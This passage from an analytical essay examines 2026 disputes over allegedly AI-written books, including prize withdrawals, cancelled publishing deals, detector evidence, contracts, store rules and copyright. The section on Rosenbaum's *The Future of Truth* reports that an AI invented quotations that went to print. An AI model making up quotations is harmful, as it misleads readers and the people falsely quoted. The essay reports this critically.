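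The Foundation's weakest decision was to refuse again to use a detector in its review. Consent is a good reason not to upload thousands of unpublished entries, but the Foundation could have asked the five winning writers for permission. Their stories had also been on Granta's website for weeks, and strangers had already scanned them. The Foundation relied instead on drafts, notes and the writers' own accounts. The detector result and the official finding contradict each other, and the public can't inspect the drafts that might explain why.

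### Rosenbaum's invented quotations

Also in May, The New York Times found that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained quotations that an AI had made up. An imprint of BenBella Books had published it. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the book's acknowledgments that he used LLMs as a resource, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

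Disclosure, which many people propose as a remedy for AI writing, didn't protect readers here. Any editor who read the acknowledgments had a reason to check the quotations, but the quotations still went to print. A ban on AI-generated prose wouldn't have helped either, because the problem was in the research. A fact-checker could have caught it by contacting the people quoted. Publishers generally leave accuracy to the author, a weakness that long predates chatbots.

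### Falade's $2.4 million deal

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, wrote *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel about a cartel fixer. Fourteen publishers bid for it in July. Minotaur, a Macmillan imprint, won with a two-book offer reported at $2.4 million, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Then rumours of AI use spread, and on 29 July Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the book.

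The agents didn't say that AI had written the novel. Marc Gerald, who had championed it, said the agency had discussed AI use with Falade before the sale but could no longer substantiate what he had told them. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. It had not used a detector, because his explanation had seemed clear and credible. Falade says a journalist uploaded the manuscript for scanning without his consent and got a report counting 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" sentences. Those counts alone prove very little about a whole novel.

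Falade denies that AI wrote any of the book. He says he ran a model on his own computer for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. He also considers it racist to assume that a Black writer's successful work can't be his own. He said of the rumours, "No one asked me anything". That is hard to reconcile with Gerald's account unless he meant the people spreading the rumours.

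Falade also told The Guardian, in a comment quoted in Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter*, that he found it hard to believe so many experienced agents and editors would have missed AI writing. This argument is weaker. Wildfire copy-edited *Shy Girl* without raising concerns, and SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which 119 people tried to tell passages of classic detective fiction from GPT-4.1's rewrites and were right 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They had only ninety seconds and about a hundred words of each text, so editors with a whole manuscript should do better. But a lack of objections from editors is still poor evidence that a person wrote the book.

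SmarterArticles concludes that the manuscript "failed to be provable" rather than failing a test. That is mostly fair, since nobody published a finding against Falade, but the conclusion gives too little weight to the agency's remark about his changing account. Agents have a reason to withdraw when they no longer believe a client, even if the client wrote every word.

### Orélien, the Goncourt and Rowohlt

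Thélyson Orélien was already a bestselling author when he faced accusations over AI. His novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") follows a schoolteacher who flees gang rule in Haiti and crosses twelve countries to reach Canada. On 2 September 2026, the Académie Goncourt put it on the first list of 16 novels for France's most prestigious literary prize. The winner receives about ten euros, but the prize can add hundreds of thousands of sales, as Murua (2026) explains in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*.

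Samuel Fitoussi's anonymous account had 92 followers when it posted the Pangram results on 21 September. Four days later the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its selection, saying it wanted to protect its own integrity and that of the prize, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Noovo Info (2026), *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection*. The Academy considered the book in all likelihood "very largely" the product of AI (translated from French; quoted in Yaktu, 2026, *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection*).

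Accounts of the detector evidence differ. In *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, de Vignemont (2026) writes that newsrooms tried other detectors and got conflicting results. The Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, said in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) that everything pointed the same way whichever detector one used. Both accounts could be right if the newsrooms and the Academy used different detectors. Claudel also cited revelations of plagiarism, so the case doesn't show what the Academy would have done about AI use alone.

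The Academy then scanned the other 15 novels. Claudel said they passed except for "a few ridiculous dregs", but didn't name the books. Scanning the whole list was fairer than scanning only the book an activist had picked out. But his remark implies that the Academy tolerates a trace of apparent AI text and rejects a book made almost entirely of it, without telling authors where the limit is.

Orélien called the accusations slander and said that he wrote the novel himself and used AI only for research. The 2019 draft he had described was potentially his best evidence. But Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that his Canadian publisher, Éditions du Boréal, confirmed to the press that he had stopped compiling proof by mid-October. His decision isn't an admission, since an author may reasonably stop trying to persuade people who have made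 up their minds.

A few days later Boréal ended its relationship with him. An outside analysis had found AI markers in the metadata of some working versions of the book, according to the German news agency dpa in idowa's *Rowohlt streicht Übersetzung von Orélien-Buch* (2026). Metadata is information in a file about how and when it was made. Such a marker suggests that someone used an AI tool on the file, but it doesn't show how much of the prose the tool generated. Boréal accepted this and said there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Fall Thélyson Orélien* (2026) nevertheless said the publisher had confirmed AI use for the novel.

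The German publisher Rowohlt had planned a translation for spring 2027 but cancelled it on 13 November, after taking its time over the decision (Knipphals, 2026, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*). Rowohlt said that literary writing remains tied to the author's own creative achievement, and that undisclosed use of generative AI undermines the claim to authorship. Because this objection refers to undisclosed use, it leaves open what Rowohlt would do with an author who admitted using AI from the start.

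Some French critics see the affair mainly as an attack on a Black immigrant. De Vignemont argues that Fitoussi, a conservative columnist, and his collaborators stood to gain politically from embarrassing a literary establishment they consider "woke". In *Monde du livre*, Kalache (2026) accuses institutions of shifting the blame onto Orélien to protect their own authority. An accuser's motives can't change a detector's score, but they can affect which authors get scanned. If activists choose the targets, even a very accurate detector will catch cheats only in the group they target.

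### Mertens and the eleven drafts

In late November an agent pulled another book that was heading for major deals, after the AI detector Pangram flagged it. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, is a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. The German publisher Ullstein had made an early offer for two books to prevent an auction, and publishers in the Netherlands and Italy had also made offers, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026).

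Mertens's agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, explained the collapse in a letter to colleagues that Schmidt reproduced on Substack. O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and Mertens had categorically denied using it. The agency's contract forbids using AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through Grammarly's and Winston's AI detectors, which classified them as human-written. She had seen eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans.

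At nine that morning, O'Keefe learned that a British publisher had concerns and had run the text through Pangram, which indicated AI generation. The same day, she stopped representing Mertens, suspended every deal and promised to undo those already agreed.

Mertens says she used Grammarly only for punctuation, grammar and formatting, and denies using an LLM to write her prose. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to support her. Entangled Text adds that she is taking legal advice.

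O'Keefe took more precautions than most agents, but her two reassuring scans don't refute Pangram's. She tested only portions of the novel, so any AI text may have been elsewhere, or the other detectors may have missed it. But her letter doesn't give Pangram's percentage or identify the passages it flagged. Someone could have traced those passages through the eleven drafts to see whether they developed gradually or appeared all at once. That would have been better evidence than the score or the number of drafts, but there was only a day to do it.

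The Commonwealth Foundation cleared Nazir on the basis of drafts and notes, but O'Keefe dropped Mertens despite the same kind of evidence. They had different interests to protect. To rule against Nazir, the Foundation would have had to overrule its judges and abandon writers to whom it owed a duty of care, whereas O'Keefe needs publishers to trust the next manuscript she sends them.

### What authors promise and what publishers have pledged

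Publishers mostly rely on warranties, contractual promises that can make an author liable if they are false. An author normally promises that the work is original and her own. But a general promise of originality may not rule out a chatbot's prose, which can be written without copying anyone. A clause that mentions AI, like the one Mertens signed with her agency, leaves less room for dispute.

Hachette asks authors to disclose AI use, but the biggest publishers have no common rule. An executive at one of the Big Five told the Journal that the company had decided not to add specific language about AI to its contracts because the technology was changing so fast, and that norms varied between imprints and editors. In their open letter, authors asked publishers to pledge never to release machine-made books, but the Big Five haven't done so. Penguin Random House says it regards AI as a tool for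 some publishing work, not a replacement for authors, which is reassuring but much vaguer than that pledge.

Simon & Schuster, by contrast, has defended an author accused of using AI. It bought *Daggermouth*, a self-published dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe that became a persistent bestseller. In summer 2026 The Atlantic reported that the book had hallmarks of AI writing, citing research in which Tuhin Chakrabarty ran it through Pangram. Wolfe denies the allegation and says generative AI doesn't belong in the writing process. Simon & Schuster said that she wrote the book and that it stood behind her. Chakrabarty suspects a commercial motive, and asked why the company would drop a book that people were enjoying.

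He may be right, but a publisher that trusts its author and distrusts detectors would behave the same way. Publishers also don't always protect their bestsellers, since Boréal dropped Orélien. Simon & Schuster publicly refuses to draw conclusions from detectors, while the publisher that scanned *Wild Horse Country* thought the result serious enough to call the agent. What happens to an author may therefore depend on which publisher reads her manuscript.

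Agents disagree just as much. To Vima describes some who refuse any client who uses AI, even for research, some who scan manuscripts, and others who don't ask and hope the subject never comes up. Emma Dries, an agent at Triangle House Literary, recently turned down a nonfiction writer who admitted using AI often but said it was only for inspiration. The writer already had several offers from other agents, and Dries doubts that the subject will ever come up again. A strict agent can thus lose a good client and teach them to say less next time, without keeping AI out of publishing. This is a good reason for the joint policy that the literary scout Kelly Farber recommends in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection* as an answer to the industry's "witch hunts".

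### Shops and labels

Amazon also requires authors who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to tell the company about AI use, as Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) notes. Readers seem to gain little from this rule. None of the thousands of self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned carried a disclosure, so either authors aren't reporting AI use or Amazon isn't passing the information on to shoppers. Coral Hart's advice to keep quiet suggests that at least some authors aren't reporting it.

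Amazon's limit of ten titles a week does even less to keep AI-written books out. It allows 520 a year, well over twice what Hart produced in her first year of generating novels. The limit may slow down someone who mass-produces travel guides automatically, but it won't affect a person who publishes an AI-written novel every other day.

Barnes & Noble, the American bookshop chain, says it goes to great lengths not to sell AI-generated books and removes any it discovers in its online store. Its chief executive, James Daunt, had earlier said on television that if customers wanted such books, "then we will stock them," though he later stressed that the company doesn't do so at present. The chain's refusal therefore seems to depend on customers continuing to object.

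Other organisations label human-written books instead. The Authors Guild in the United States lets writers add a "human authored" certification after signing a statement, and the Society of Authors in Britain has a logo with the same wording. These labels avoid one problem with disclosure, because writers who have used no AI have good reason to want them, but so do writers who lie about using it. The labels could still be useful if the organisations checked a random sample of labelled books and withdrew the label from authors who had lied.

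### Why copyright matters to a publisher

American copyright law gives publishers a financial reason to care who wrote a book. When Minotaur offered millions for Falade's novels, it was bidding mainly for exclusive rights. If anyone else could legally print the same text, much of what it was buying would be worthless.

Under American law, only human authorship creates copyright. The US Copyright Office said in March 2023 guidance that machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship gets no protection. On 2 March 2026, seventeen days before Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place an appeals court's ruling that a copyrighted work must have a human author.

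The *Thaler* case didn't settle how much a person must contribute when working with a chatbot to qualify for copyright, because Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. In a novel written partly by AI, copyright would still cover the passages that the human author wrote. Suppose an LLM wrote 70,000 of a novel's 90,000 words, with too little human input for copyright to cover them. A rival could in theory reprint those 70,000 words but would infringe copyright by including the other 20,000, and might be unable to tell them apart.

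That makes outright piracy less tempting than the rule suggests, but uncertainty itself lowers a book's price, because a film studio doesn't want to spend a fortune on a story and then argue in court about which parts it owns. Axios cites a Deadline report that Falade's deal ultimately collapsed because any AI use might leave the book and its adaptations without copyright. That would explain why the agents said they couldn't verify his authorship. A buyer needs good evidence that the rights exist, so doubt can ruin a sale even when nobody has proved anything against the author.

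The Journal's report describes the ban on AI text in manuscripts as one of the few firm rules the industry has been able to enforce, and copyright is the reason. But publishers can legally sell books without copyright, and they make money from Jane Austen's novels, which anyone can reprint. Copyright also matters much less for cheap books. An author who sells 250 copies of each romance and releases another two days later has little to fear from piracy. Copyright therefore discourages AI writing most in expensive trade deals and least on Amazon, where AI writing is most common.

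It also leaves plenty of room for AI-assisted books. A novelist who uses a chatbot for research but writes the book herself still owns her text. If courts decide that extensively rewriting a chatbot's draft counts as human authorship, publishers may be able to buy some books that began as such drafts without giving up exclusive rights.

### Does refusal work?

The cancellations are evidence that publishers can refuse a book. *Shy Girl* had been on sale in Britain for four months before Hachette withdrew it, while the suspicions about Falade and Mertens ended their deals before publication. In Mertens's case, a publisher ran the scan instead of waiting for a YouTube reviewer or a newspaper to raise suspicions. Routine scans would stop most barely edited AI-generated novels, and would cost very little compared with an advance.

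One agent who dislikes AI told the Journal, "thank God, we're still canceling these books", but wasn't sure this would last. That doubt is reasonable, because the cancellations depend on publishers fearing embarrassment or lost copyright more than they want a hit. Cindy Spiegel, who co-runs the independent publisher Spiegel and Grau, doesn't expect AI to produce anything original, but she would consider a phenomenal AI book if it carried a clear disclaimer.

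On a pessimistic reading, the book trade catches only careless authors and makes innocent ones prove their innocence. The first claim is plausible, since heavy rewriting makes AI text harder to detect. Accused authors have also had to prove their innocence. Falade and Mertens both offered drafts and notes, but lost their deals without any independent body examining that evidence. Axios goes further and argues that neither disclosing AI use nor denying it now protects people accused of it.

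However, nobody has shown that any of these authors was falsely accused. Pangram's low error rate makes it unlikely that every novel it flagged was free of AI text, but any one of the authors may be telling the truth. The present system could therefore ruin an innocent writer, and nobody would have a good way to discover the mistake.

Publishers could make the procedure fairer without better software. They could scan every manuscript under the same written rule before making an offer, show the author the flagged passages, and compare them with earlier drafts. Prizes could also publish their rules in advance. The Oscars changed theirs this year so that generative AI creations can't win the acting and writing awards. With such a rule, people at least know what they are promising, though AI use remains hard to detect.

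Even a perfect record on known cases would leave out the books that nobody suspected, so the number of known cases alone can't show how many AI-written books were published. If five AI-written trade books come to light in a year, publishers probably released about ten if each had a 50 percent chance of discovery, or about 500 if the chance was 1 percent.

Scanning books that nobody has accused is more informative. When Pangram checked the Commonwealth Prize archive, it gave the 2025 overall winner an AI score of 88 percent, a year after the judges chose it. The Foundation has objected to people questioning past winners, but a suspected case can come to light only in retrospect, as this one did. By contrast, the Academy found only traces of AI in the 15 remaining Goncourt novels. That sample is so small, however, that even if all 15 are human-written, nearly one in five similar novels could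 be AI-written.

A large publisher could get a much better estimate by running an AI detector on everything it has released since 2023. It has little incentive to publish the results, because every flagged novel would be one it had already sold.
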